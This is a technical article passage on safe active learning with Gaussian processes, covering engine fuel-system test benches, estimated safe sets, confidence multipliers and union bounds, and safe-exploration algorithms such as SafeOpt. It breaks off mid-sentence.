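# Safe active learning: choosing informative experiments while avoiding inputs that cause failure

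## The problem and the tools it needs

Safe active learning means choosing experiments one after another on a system that some experiments would damage. The experimenter wants each measurement to improve a model as much as possible but does not know in advance which inputs are dangerous. The problem arises with engine test benches, robots and chemical reactors. The usual approach, which developed around 2015, fits one statistical model to the quantity of interest and another to a measure of safety, and runs an experiment only where the safety model predicts no harm.

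The fuel system of a petrol engine is a typical case. The crankshaft drives a pump that pushes fuel at high pressure into a rail, which supplies the injectors. Engineers who calibrate the engine want a model that predicts rail pressure from the engine speed and the pump setting. Some combinations would raise the pressure above what the hardware can withstand, and they can find out which only by measuring. In the 2016 conference paper *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues point out that an automatic cut-out does not remove the problem, because merely attempting a bad setting stresses the parts, wastes bench time and may force an emergency shutdown.

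Two unknown functions describe the task. The target function f is the quantity the experimenter wants to predict at each input. The safety function g is a quantity measured in the same experiments and scaled so that the safe region is the set of inputs where g is at least 0. The remaining inputs make up the failure region. Schillinger and colleagues use g = 1 − p/p_max, where p is the rail pressure and p_max is the highest permissible pressure. *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems* (Zimmer, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a limit of 18 MPa for such a system in a car. With that limit, a setting that produces 13.5 MPa has g = 0.25, and one that produces 20 MPa has g = −0.11. Here f and g carry the same information because both come from the pressure. They can also describe different quantities. In another experiment, Zimmer and colleagues modelled the hydrocarbons and oxygen in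 an engine's exhaust while keeping the engine's temperature below a threshold.

The learner aims to predict f accurately throughout the safe region without ever querying an input where g is below 0. These aims conflict because a measurement is most informative where the model is most uncertain, which is usually far from everything measured so far, where there is also the least evidence of safety. The most informative input may even lie in the failure region. A learner that only repeats settings it has already tried takes no risk, but it learns nothing new beyond averaging out some noise. The learner therefore has to move outward, in steps short enough for the existing measurements to provide evidence that each one is safe.

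Safe active learning also needs a seed, the set of inputs that the experimenter knows to be safe before learning begins. Schillinger and colleagues used a single setting. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the method with a small rectangle of settings that domain experts can declare safe.

### Gaussian process regression

In active learning, a machine learning system chooses its own training data. *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, a founding paper by Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, contrasts this with the more common "passive" learning, in which the system receives data that somebody else has gathered. Choosing helps most when data are expensive, and the paper mentions industrial settings where one training point takes days and costs thousands of dollars. To choose well, the system needs a model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.

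A Gaussian process (GP) does both. It treats the unknown function as random, with a normal distribution over its value at every input. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Li and Wang (2025), in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the common kernels. The one that recurs throughout safe active learning is the squared exponential:

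$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here s² is the variance of the function before any data arrive. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The function takes nearly the same value at two inputs much closer together than ℓ, and a measurement several length scales away from an input is almost useless for predicting the function there.

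Suppose the experimenter has measured at n inputs and collected the results in a vector y, each with independent normal noise of variance τ². If the mean before any data is zero, conditioning the normal distribution on y gives a normal prediction at any input x, with this mean and variance:

$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x)$$

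K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, k_n(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each measured input, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how close the measured inputs are to x.

The results y do not appear in the second formula, so for fixed kernel parameters the learner can calculate how much a candidate experiment would shrink the uncertainty before anyone runs it. Most of what follows depends on this. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of n, which is negligible for the 25 measurements of a fuel-system campaign but a burden for many thousands.

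Safe active learning fits one GP to the measurements of f and another to those of g. σ_f is the standard deviation for the target function f, and μ_g and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation for the safety function g.

### Two ways to value a query

An acquisition function is the score by which the learner ranks candidate inputs. Leaving safety aside for the moment, two scores are standard.

The simpler one is the variance itself, so the learner queries the input where σ_f is largest. *Traditional kriging versus modern Gaussian processes for large-scale mining data* (2022) traces this rule to work by David MacKay in 1992. Information theory justifies it. The entropy of a normal distribution, a measure of uncertainty, is ½ log(2πeσ²), which rises with σ, so the outcome is hardest to predict at the input with the highest variance. MacKay's paper, *Information-based objective functions for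 active data selection*, derives several criteria of this kind and warns that they all assume the model can represent the true function.

The other score looks at the whole domain. For each candidate x the learner computes what the variance would be everywhere after a measurement at x, averages it over the domain, and picks the x that leaves the smallest average. (The formula in Li and Wang's tutorial prints a maximum where a minimum is meant.) Cohn and colleagues estimate the average from a set of reference points. For a GP the calculation is short, because a measurement at x lowers the variance at another input x′ by

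$$\frac{c_n(x,x')^2}{\sigma_n^2(x)+\tau^2}$$

where c_n(x, x′) is the covariance that remains between the two values given the data so far.

A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose the domain runs from −3 to 3, s and ℓ are both 1, and the learner has one noise-free measurement of f, at 0. The variance at x is then 1 − e^(−x²), which is largest at the two ends of the domain, so the highest-variance rule queries 3 or −3. Half of what such a measurement reveals concerns inputs outside the domain. The averaged criterion chooses a point near 1.9 or −1.9, which lowers the average variance from 0.70 to 0.45, whereas a query at the end lowers it to 0.56. *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments* (2008) reports that, in practice too, designs that follow the averaged criterion place fewer points near the boundaries. The averaged criterion takes more computation,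 because the work grows with the number of candidates times the number of reference points, while the highest-variance rule needs only one variance per candidate.

Most safe methods nevertheless query the input with the highest variance, or equivalently the highest entropy. Zimmer and colleagues do so for speed, since a test bench should not stand idle while the next query is computed. The rule's tendency to choose points near boundaries also does less harm here than in ordinary active learning. When the learner may query only inputs that look safe, the variance is often highest at the edge of the permitted region, and a measurement there can extend the region. This benefit is incidental, and the risk is also greatest at the edge.

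### The estimated safe set

At any input, the GP for g gives a probability that g is at least 0. This probability equals Φ(μ_g/σ_g), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The learner demands that it reach some level, which amounts to demanding that the predicted mean clear zero by a certain number of standard deviations. That number is the confidence multiplier β, and the inputs that pass form the estimated safe set:

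$$S_n = \{x : \mu_{g,n}(x) - \beta\,\sigma_{g,n}(x) \ge 0\}$$

With β = 2, every input in the set has a predicted probability of at least 0.977 of being safe. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the square root of β as the multiplier, so β = 4 in that paper means two standard deviations. If there are several safety functions, an input must pass the test for each. With three independent functions and β = 2 for each, the predicted probability that an input is safe on all three is at least 0.93.

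*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) formulates the core of safe active learning as maximising σ_f(x) subject to a cap on the probability that x is unsafe. The full procedure repeats this optimisation in a loop.

1. Fit the GPs for f and g to all measurements so far.
2. Compute the estimated safe set.
3. Query the input in that set with the highest acquisition score.
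4. Add the measured values of f and g to the data and return to step 1.

How large β should be depends on the consequences of a violation. Zimmer and colleagues would ask for a probability very close to one if a violation causes a crash or an explosion, and would accept a lower one if it causes an unwanted shutdown.

The simplest possible example shows what β costs. Take a single input x, a squared-exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1, a prior mean of zero, and one noise-free observation, g(0) = 2. Before that observation the mean of g is 0 and the standard deviation 1 everywhere, so the lower bound is −β at every input and the estimated safe set is empty. This is why the learner needs a seed. After the observation, the formulas for the mean and variance reduce to

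$$\mu_g(x) = 2e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad \sigma_g^2(x) = 1-e^{-x^2}$$

and x belongs to the estimated safe set when

$$2e^{-x^2/2} \ge \beta\sqrt{1-e^{-x^2}}$$

Both sides are non-negative, so squaring keeps the inequality. Collecting terms gives e^(−x²)(4 + β²) ≥ β², and taking logarithms gives

$$|x| \le \sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{4}{\beta^2}\right)}$$

The certified radius is therefore 1.27 for β = 1, 0.83 for β = 2 and 0.61 for β = 3, in units of the length scale. The 4 in the formula is the square of the observed value. Doubling the safety margin, to g(0) = 4, would increase the radius at β = 2 only from 0.83 to 1.27, so a large margin at one input adds rather little to the distance that can be certified.

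Suppose the learner takes a step with β = 2, and f has the same kernel and one measurement, also at 0. Inside the certified interval, σ_f is largest at the two ends, so the highest-variance rule can choose x = 0.83 as the next query. The GP predicts g = 1.41 there, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the measurement is 1.41, the right-hand end of the interval moves to 1.37. If it is 0.4, which is still safe, the end moves only to 0.96. The learner's steps therefore shrink automatically as it approaches the failure region. Without the safety constraint, it would have gone as far from 0 as the domain allows. At x = 3, the predicted mean of g is 0.02 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so a query there would be about as likely to fail as to be safe.

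That coin toss also limits how far a learner can explore. Far from the data, the prediction for g returns to the prior, under which no input counts as safe for any positive β. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far from the measured inputs a learner can certify an input as safe. In their example, a function has two safe regions more than 0.7 apart. With ten measurements, β = 2 and the kernel they fitted, no input more than about 0.56 from the data can qualify, so a learner that starts in one region never finds the other. The reachable safe region is the part of the safe region that a learner can certify step by step from the seed without an unsafe query, and it may be much smaller than the whole. The exception is a prior mean of g more than β standard deviations above zero, which makes every input count as safe before any measurement. The safety test then rules nothing out until data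 contradict the prior.

Schillinger and colleagues tested the loop on the fuel system, starting from one safe setting and stopping at 25 measurements, about the number industry would use for a system of this complexity. In simulation, an average of 0.8 of the 25 measurements fell in the failure region, and the final model classified 99.4% of the safe test points as safe. Those runs re-estimated the kernel parameters as data came in, with caps on the length scale of g. When the team instead fixed the parameters from five initial measurements, an average of 14.7 queries were unsafe. On a real car with a 1.4-litre engine, two runs averaged 0.5 unsafe queries, close to the boundary. The pressure model had a root mean square error of 0.70, against 0.62 for a model trained on a space-filling design, which spreads points evenly and ignores the pressure limit. Two runs are limited evidence, but the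 loss of accuracy looks modest given that the method had to learn the limit while taking measurements.

### From one query to a whole campaign

β controls the risk of each query, but the engine's owner cares about the chance that anything goes wrong during the whole campaign. Even if each query is safe with probability 0.977, that chance grows with the number of queries.

The union bound connects the two. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of n queries has a probability of at most α of being unsafe, then

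$$P(\text{at least one unsafe query}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{query } i \text{ is unsafe}) \le n\alpha$$

To keep the total risk below δ, it is enough to limit the risk of each of the n queries to α = δ/n by setting the multiplier to β = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/n). For a total risk of 0.001 over 20 queries, the limit is 0.00005 per query. This requires β of about 3.89, which reduces the certified radius in the one-observation example to 0.48.

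| β | Highest risk per query | Bound over 20 queries | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | none (the sum exceeds 1) | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.027 | 0.61 |
| 3.89 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.48 |

For a campaign of 20 queries, the common choice of two standard deviations guarantees only that the chance of at least one failure is below 46%. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand shrinks the radius by about two fifths. Longer campaigns shrink it only a little more, because the tails of the normal distribution are so thin. For 200 queries with the same total risk, β rises to 4.42 and the radius falls to 0.43.

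The bound does not require the queries to be independent, so it still applies when the learner chooses each one based on earlier results. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024), which uses the 0.977 threshold in its experiments, cautions that points chosen this way may be unsafe more often than the threshold suggests. If the GP is the right model, this is not a concern, because the predicted probability already accounts for all past data. Each query then carries a risk of at most α however the learner chose it, and the sum still holds. But the union bound cannot correct for errors in the GP's probabilities. A β of 3.89 relies on the model being right about events that happen once in 20,000 trials, which a few dozen measurements cannot check.

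### Constrained optimisation and safe optimisation

Many methods for costly experiments handle constraints without being safe in this sense. In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) distinguish feasibility constraints from safety constraints by what happens when an experiment breaks them. Breaking a feasibility constraint only produces a result of no practical use, whereas breaking a safety constraint damages equipment or injures someone. They describe each problem by its failure budget, the number of unsafe evaluations the experimenter can tolerate. The budget can be generous for a computer simulation, where a crash only loses some time, but it may be zero for a prototype engine. An unsafe experiment may also return no measurement, so that the learner finds out only that it failed.

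Safe active learning removes risky inputs from consideration before it compares scores, however informative they are expected to be. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on constrained learning with GPs instead folded the constraint into the acquisition function, for example by multiplying the score of each input by its probability of satisfying the constraint. Such a rule can still choose a risky input if its original score is high enough. In the one-observation example, a learner that maximises the variance of f times the probability of safety would query near x = 1.4 and accept about one chance in five of failure. That is sensible if a failed trial wastes an hour of computing.

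Safe Bayesian optimisation also avoids unsafe inputs, but it aims to find a function's maximum rather than to predict the function everywhere. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) searches for the maximum of an unknown function while requiring every sampled value to stay above a safety threshold, and its examples include the comfort of medical patients. An optimiser can stop sampling a safe region as soon as the model rules out a maximum there. A learner that must predict f everywhere has to measure that region too, even if the values there are poor, because an engine controller will need the pressure at ordinary settings as well as at the best one.

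Safe active learning and safe optimisation otherwise use much the same methods. Li and colleagues point out that their safe active learning algorithm becomes a safe optimiser if the acquisition function is replaced and the estimated safe set is kept. Their theorem about unreachable regions does not involve the acquisition function, so it also applies to safe optimisers that use the same kind of safe set. Results about how many queries a method needs do not transfer so easily, because finding one good input can take far fewer measurements than mapping the whole safe region.

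## First methods: the most uncertain point predicted to be safe (to 2015)

Several fields had worked on parts of this problem before 2015. Researchers in constrained optimisation learned unknown constraints while searching for an optimum. Structural engineers located failure boundaries with few simulations. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, studied how to explore without making irreversible mistakes.

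### Weighting a score by the chance of safety

In 1998, Schonlau and colleagues weighted acquisition scores by the probability of satisfying a constraint, for computer models that take a lot of computation to run. In 2014, Gelbart and colleagues applied the idea to constraints that the optimiser must learn from noisy measurements. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause describe these methods as suited to problems where the final answer must satisfy the constraint but the search may violate it.

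Two candidates show why the approach does not keep a learner safe. Suppose a query at A would yield 10 units of information and has a 50% chance of being safe, while a query at B would yield 4 units and has a 99% chance. The weighted scores are

$$A:\ 10 \times 0.50 = 5.00 \qquad\qquad B:\ 4 \times 0.99 = 3.96$$

so the learner chooses A and has an even chance of breaking the equipment. The product is the right score if a failed experiment yields no information and does no harm, because it is then simply the expected information. If each failure costs C, in the same units as information, the expected value of a query with probability p of being safe and information I becomes pI − (1 − p)C. B is then the better choice as soon as C exceeds about 2.1.

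A large C makes the learner more careful, but someone has to decide how many units of information are equivalent to a wrecked engine. With any finite C, the learner will still take a risk if the input offers enough information. With C = 100, for example, an input with a 50% chance of failure would beat B if it offered more than 106 units. The strict cap used in safe active learning prevents this, but it is crude because it rejects an input just below the required probability of being safe in favor of one just above it, even if the rejected input is a hundred times as informative.

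Weighting is still used where failures do little harm. Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 method in which a failure is a crashed simulation. The method multiplies an input's expected improvement by its probability of not failing.

### Sampling the failure boundary

Structural engineers want to know how likely a bridge or an aircraft part is to fail under random loads. They simulate the structure, and because each simulation is slow, they fit a GP to a function g that is negative where the structure fails. The estimate depends on getting the sign of g right, so a common rule runs the next simulation where this ratio is smallest:

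$$\frac{|\mu_g(x)|}{\sigma_g(x)}$$

The probability that the predicted sign is wrong is Φ of minus this ratio, and this probability reaches one half where the predicted mean is zero. Safe active learning uses nearly the same ratio for the opposite purpose, permitting a query only if μ_g/σ_g is at least β. The inputs that the reliability rule ranks highest are therefore ones that a safe learner must not query. Querying them in a simulator does no harm, because a simulated collapse uses only computing time.

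Schillinger (2019), in *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, tried this sampling on hardware, using the fuel system described earlier. The 13 added measurements were at settings where a classifier's output lay between 0.3 and 0.55, on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Seven broke the pressure limit. Because the points lay close to the true boundary, most of these violations were small, but the pressure model also hardly improved.

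### Exploration without dead ends

Moldovan and Abbeel studied safe exploration in reinforcement learning in 2012. In reinforcement learning, sequences of actions can be dangerous as well as single actions. For example, a rover may drive into a crater that it cannot climb out of. Researchers in this field therefore require a form of ergodicity, which Kim and colleagues explain to mean that the agent must be able to reach a state without passing through unsafe states, and then return from it to a set of states known to be safe.

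A test bench held at fixed settings is simpler, because the experimenter can usually go back to an earlier setting, but the route between settings still matters. Schillinger's software checks both the next query and the path to it from a known safe setting. It varies the inputs slowly to avoid overshoot and returns the engine to the safe setting after each measurement.

### The 2015 algorithm

In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) combined an information criterion for learning f with a strict safety test. They select the point with the largest σ_f within the estimated safe set, a rule that later work adopted. Unlike the safety model introduced earlier, theirs is a GP classifier that accepts two kinds of data.

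Schillinger explains the reason with engine examples. Some experiments return only a label, safe or unsafe. Others also return a number that shows how close the system came to failing. A component may tolerate slight overheating for a short time, so the experimenter can record temperatures a little beyond the limit, but not far. The sensor that measures the ratio of air to fuel may give no useful number on the safe side. When an engine burns extra fuel to cool its parts, the reading falls from 1 towards 0.7 and shows how much extra it is using. Below 0.68 the engine could stall. At exactly 1 the engine is safe, but the reading doesn't show how safe.

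The classifier assumes a hidden function g that is positive where the system is safe. Write c for the labels (+1 for safe, −1 for unsafe) and h for the numerical warnings, which are noisy measurements of g scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1. With a common choice for the label term, the distribution of g given the data is

$$p(g \mid c,h) \propto \mathcal N(g;0,K)\,\prod_i \Phi\big(c_i\,g(x_i)\big)\,\prod_j \mathcal N\big(h_j;\,g(x_j),\tau^2\big)$$

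The posterior over g is proportional to the GP prior multiplied by a factor for each observation. The factor for a label is larger when g has the correct sign, and the factor for a warning is a normal density around the measured value. The label factors make the posterior non-normal, so the algorithm uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred at its peak. The safety test then uses a mean, a standard deviation and a multiplier, as usual.

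Labels carry much less information than warnings. If g has prior mean 0 and variance 1 at an input, then after one "unsafe" label its exact distribution there has mean −0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. The probability that g is positive is still 25%, because this label term allows for mistaken labels. Without the label, a measured warning of −0.5 with noise variance 0.01 lowers that probability to less than one in a million.

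### The failure bound and what it assumes

Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. Schreiter's 2020 thesis, *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes*, derives bounds for static and time-varying experiments under assumptions it calls reasonable. The original method makes two assumptions that are hard to meet in practice. Schillinger points out that it takes the kernel parameters as given, and according to Kim and colleagues, it assumes an upper limit on the expected number of failures.

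The expected number of failures is the sum of the individual risks. By the union bound, the chance of any failure is at most this sum, so limiting the expected number also limits that chance. A successor, *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024; first presented in 2018), splits the permitted total risk equally among the queries, assuming safe initial data and a calibrated GP.

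### How many initial measurements

The kernel parameters of a new machine are unknown, so Schreiter and colleagues suggest estimating them from initial measurements spread over an area known to be safe. The algorithm can formally start from one safe measurement, but estimating the parameters takes more. Schillinger tested how many initial measurements are needed in the fuel-system simulations described earlier, using a regression model of safety instead of the classifier. Each run had 25 measurements, and every query had to have a 99% probability of being safe. The initial measurements came from an area covering about a fifth of the safe region. The results are averages over ten runs, and the fourth column gives the most failures a calibrated model would allow at a 1% chance of failure per query.

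| Initial measurements | Queries chosen afterwards | Unsafe measurements | Expected at most | Error of the pressure model | Safe test points recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14.7 | 0.20 | 4.51% | 78.5% |
| 12 | 13 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.29% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.03% | 97.9% |
| Only the seed, with a capped length scale | 24 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.30% | 99.4% |

Five initial measurements were far too few. Twenty made the campaign safe but left only five queries for learning, which raised the model's error to more than three times that of the run with twelve. Twelve was a good compromise, but an engineer with a new system could not know that in advance.

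Every row exceeds its expected maximum, although a single failure in ten runs is enough to produce the 0.1. The figure in the first row is more than seventy times its expected maximum. Part of this excess may come from a fallback that Schillinger describes for this system, which tries settings near a failed one, without the usual safety test, until one works. The simulator was a GP fitted to earlier measurements, so the comparison should have favoured the method. The most likely cause is an overestimate of the length scale of g, which Schillinger found was common when the fitting procedure had little data. Certified distances are proportional to the length scale, so an estimate three times too large lets the learner step three times too far.

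The last row of the table uses a rule of thumb instead of initial measurements. For a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, the expected number of times the function rises through zero over a distance Δx is Δx/(2πℓ). Schillinger considers three equally likely layouts in one dimension, with the safe region at the left, in the middle or at the right of the domain. Moving from left to right, g rises through zero once in the last two layouts and never in the first, which averages to 2/3. Setting the two equal gives

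$$\ell = \frac{\Delta x}{2\pi \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx \frac{\Delta x}{4}$$

The software fixes ℓ at a quarter of the domain for the first five measurements, then estimates it but caps it at that value until the tenth. It raises the cap to half the domain until the twentieth measurement and then removes it. Schillinger offers this as motivation, not proof. The schedule assumes that safety changes slowly across the domain, which would be false for a machine with a narrow dangerous resonance. Fixing the parameters throughout has its own drawbacks. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* reports that re-estimating them during the campaign worked better in its authors' experience.

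### Controllers as inputs

Schreiter and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulation on an inverted pendulum, which a controller has to hold upright. In this policy exploration task, each input to the learner is a choice of controller, and a bad one lets the pendulum fall. The dangerous inputs can form a region too complicated for an engineer to specify beforehand. Crespi (2019), in *Dynamic Safe Active Learning with NARX Gaussian Processes*, considers the ability to handle such regions an advantage over early safe optimisers, which could only constrain the output they were optimising to stay above a lower limit.

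Schillinger later ran a similar task on a real car. The learner varied the two gains of a rail-pressure controller, and in each experiment the controller had to follow a pressure curve for about 20 seconds at constant engine speed. The target function f was a score that penalised tracking errors and jerky control. A controller counted as unsafe if it exceeded the pressure limit or scored too badly to be worth the test time. With 50 queries, the active learner and a safe optimiser also tested each chose two or three unsafe controllers, all close to the safety boundary. This low count reflects a good deal of preparation, since the runs used a prior mean of −1 for g, which made unexplored gains count as unsafe by default, and several other settings had been tuned in simulation.

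### Why regression replaced the classifier

The controller experiment also used regression for g. Schillinger gives two practical reasons for abandoning the classifier. The usual way to fit kernel parameters is to maximise the probability of the observed data, which does not work when all the labels are of the same class. A careful learner starting from a very safe input will have only safe labels, so it could not fit its safety model without observing a failure, which it is trying to avoid.

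The other reason is that a failure gives the classifier so little information that the learner may repeat it. In an artificial example, Schillinger's learner made an unsafe query at step 12 and then four more very close to it, finding a safe input only at step 17. The failed experiments had returned no measurement of f, so the same neighbourhood remained the most informative. The labels showed only that g was negative there, possibly only slightly, and a nearby point still passed the safety test.

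Regression uses the measured safety value directly. Suppose the pressure limit is 18 MPa and the learner has measured at settings 1, 2 and 3. In one system the pressures are 4.5, 9 and 13.5 MPa, which gives g = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In another the pressure is 4.5 MPa each time, so g stays at 0.75. A classifier trained on labels alone receives three "safe" labels in both cases. A GP regression with s = 1, ℓ = 2 and negligible noise predicts g = 0.11 at setting 4 in the first system and 0.70 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.21 in both. At β = 2 it permits setting 4 only in the second system. Zimmer and colleagues prefer regression because it takes account of the distance to the critical level and approaches the boundary slowly.

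Schillinger's fuel-system data allow a more direct comparison of classification and regression. An older method follows a fixed plan of measurements and skips those that its classifier predicts to be unsafe. Schillinger replaced the classifier with a regression model and replayed the recorded data. The new model could estimate the safety boundary before any unsafe measurement by extrapolating from the safe ones. By the end, it correctly classified 99.0% of safe and 96.7% of unsafe test points, the best result of all the methods in the thesis. However, the required probability of safety was only 50%, because a stricter test could have rejected every remaining point in the plan.

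However, regression needs a number from every experiment, and a failed experiment may not return one. In the controller experiment, Schillinger entered g = −0.1 for each failure. A more negative value makes the learner more cautious, so this value is another setting to tune. An invented constant also lacks the normally distributed noise that the GP assumes. The original classifier could handle such failures without an invented value. Regression was still more practical for systems with a continuous reading throughout the safe region. It also gives the mean and variance exactly, with no Laplace approximation.

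### A criterion that ignores the safety model

Replacing the classifier did not change the selection rule. The score depends on σ_f alone, and g only determines which inputs the learner may consider, so the score doesn't account for how much a query would improve the safety model.

The one-observation example from the previous section shows the effect of this omission. With β = 2, the certified interval ends at 0.83. Suppose f varies much faster than g, with length scales of 0.1 and 1 respectively. After one measurement at 0, σ_f is practically the same at 0.4 and 0.83, because both are several of f's length scales from the data. But if g turns out as predicted, a query at 0.83 moves the right-hand end of the interval to 1.37, while one at 0.4 moves it only to 1.19. The criterion does not take this difference into account. When f varies rapidly, a learner can therefore take many measurements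 in the interior while the estimated safe set grows slowly, and a campaign of 25 measurements may end before it has reached much of the region it could have certified.

The safety test adds to the problem because it rejects inputs where σ_g, the uncertainty about safety, is large, unless their predicted mean is also large. The learner can reduce its uncertainty about the rejected inputs only by measuring permitted inputs nearby, and the 2015 criterion does not direct it to those nearby inputs.

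## Enlarging the safe region on purpose (2015 to 2019)

Unlike the criterion of Schreiter and colleagues, SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in the same year, takes into account whether a query could extend the estimated safe set. SafeOpt is a safe optimiser, so it searches for a maximum, and its g is f minus the safety threshold. Its expansion rule can be separated from that search, and most later work on deliberate expansion starts from it.

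### How SafeOpt chooses a query

SafeOpt works on a finite grid of inputs and needs a Lipschitz constant L, a known limit on how fast g can change. For any two inputs a distance d(x, x′) apart,

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

Each round has five steps.

1. For every input, compute a lower bound l(x) = μ_g(x) − βσ_g(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ_g(x) + βσ_g(x). Keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far, so that an input never loses its certification.
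2. Certify every input x′ for which some already certified x satisfies l(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0.
3. List the potential maximisers, the certified inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound among certified inputs.
4. List the expanders, the certified inputs x for which u(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0 at some uncertified x′.
5. Query the input with the widest interval, u(x) − l(x), among the potential maximisers and expanders.

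Suppose L = 2, so g can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the lower bound at x is 1.2, every input within 1.2/2 = 0.6 of x is safe. If the upper bound at x is 2.0, the true value could be as high as 2.0, and a precise measurement of that value would certify inputs up to 2.0/2 = 1.0 away. The input x is therefore an expander if an uncertified input lies within 1.0 of it.

Now suppose the domain starts at 0 and SafeOpt has certified everything up to 3. Three of the certified inputs have these bounds:

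| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Might certify up to | Expander | Potential maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | no | yes |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.55 | no | no |
| 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 | yes | no |

Of these three inputs, SafeOpt queries 2.4. The interval at 1.0 is 50% wider, but the maximum cannot be there, and even the most favourable measurement there would not certify any new inputs as safe. If repeated measurements at 2.4 narrow its interval to [1.55, 1.65], the certified region grows from 3 to about 3.17.

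A learner that has to predict f everywhere should not skip 1.0, because it knows least there. If the whole estimated safe set replaces the potential maximisers, adding the expanders changes nothing, because they already belong to that set. The rule then reduces to querying the most uncertain certified input, as Schreiter and colleagues did. To expand the safe set deliberately while learning f, a method has to give expanders some priority over other inputs.

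*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes expanding the safe region the whole task, for a rover on an unknown map. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, explores everything the rover can safely reach instead of searching for a maximum, and it avoids places with no safe way out.

The expander test is crude because an input that might certify one new grid point counts the same as one that might certify a hundred. Later scores based on information gain address this weakness.

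### What a safe learner can reach

No safe method can be expected to find the best input in the entire domain, so Sui and colleagues define what SafeOpt could certify if it measured g to within an error ε. Starting from a set S of safe inputs, one step of certification gives

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : g(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge 0 \text{ for some } x' \in S\}$$

The reachable safe region is the set obtained by repeating the step from the seed until nothing more is added. It depends on L and ε as well as on g.

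For example, let g(x) = 1 − x, so that the boundary is at 1, and start from a seed at 0 with ε = 0.1 and grid points 0.05 apart. The true Lipschitz constant is 1. With L = 1, a single step certifies everything up to 0.90. With L = 2, it takes five steps and stops at 0.85, because the next grid point is too far away to certify. With L = 4, it takes eight steps and stops at 0.75. Overestimating L therefore requires more queries and certifies a smaller region. Underestimating L is dangerous because it can certify unsafe inputs. If g falls at a rate of 4 and the engineer sets L = 2, a lower bound of 1.2 certifies inputs up to 0.6 away, although g could reach zero 0.3 away.

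Some later versions derive the limit from the kernel instead. Every kernel defines a norm, which measures how large and irregular a function is, and a distance d_k with d_k(x, x′)² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′). A function whose norm is at most B cannot change by more than B d_k(x, x′) between two inputs. With a squared-exponential kernel, s = ℓ = 1 and B = 2, a lower bound of 1.2 at one input certifies inputs within 0.63 of it as safe, close to the 0.6 above. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses this form of the rule but keeps SafeOpt's expanders and maximisers. The engineer then supplies one constant instead of two, but B is harder to interpret than a rate of change.

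SafeOpt also cannot cross gaps in the safe region like the one in Li and colleagues' example. *GoSafe* (2021) reports an experiment on a real pendulum driven by a rotating arm, where the safe controllers formed two separate areas. SafeOpt could only explore the area it started in. GoSafe found the other by trying controllers outside the certified set and switching to a backup controller when a trial became risky. SafeOpt lost little by missing the second area, because the best controller there was only slightly better. The gap would have mattered more to a method for learning f, which would have had no data from the second area.

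### The guarantee and its price

SafeOpt's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query is safe and the algorithm eventually finds an input whose value is within ε of the best in the reachable region. The probability δ covers the whole campaign, so no separate union bound over queries is needed. The theorem assumes that the seed is safe, L is correct, the noise is bounded, and B, here a limit on the squared norm of the modelled function, is known.

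SafeOpt converges because the learner keeps measuring expanders as long as the estimated safe set does not grow, and these measurements shrink the expanders' confidence intervals. Once all these intervals are narrower than ε, either the next measurement extends the set or SafeOpt has already certified every input reachable at that accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the potential maximisers.

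The constants are another matter. The theorem uses a confidence multiplier that grows with the number of queries n:

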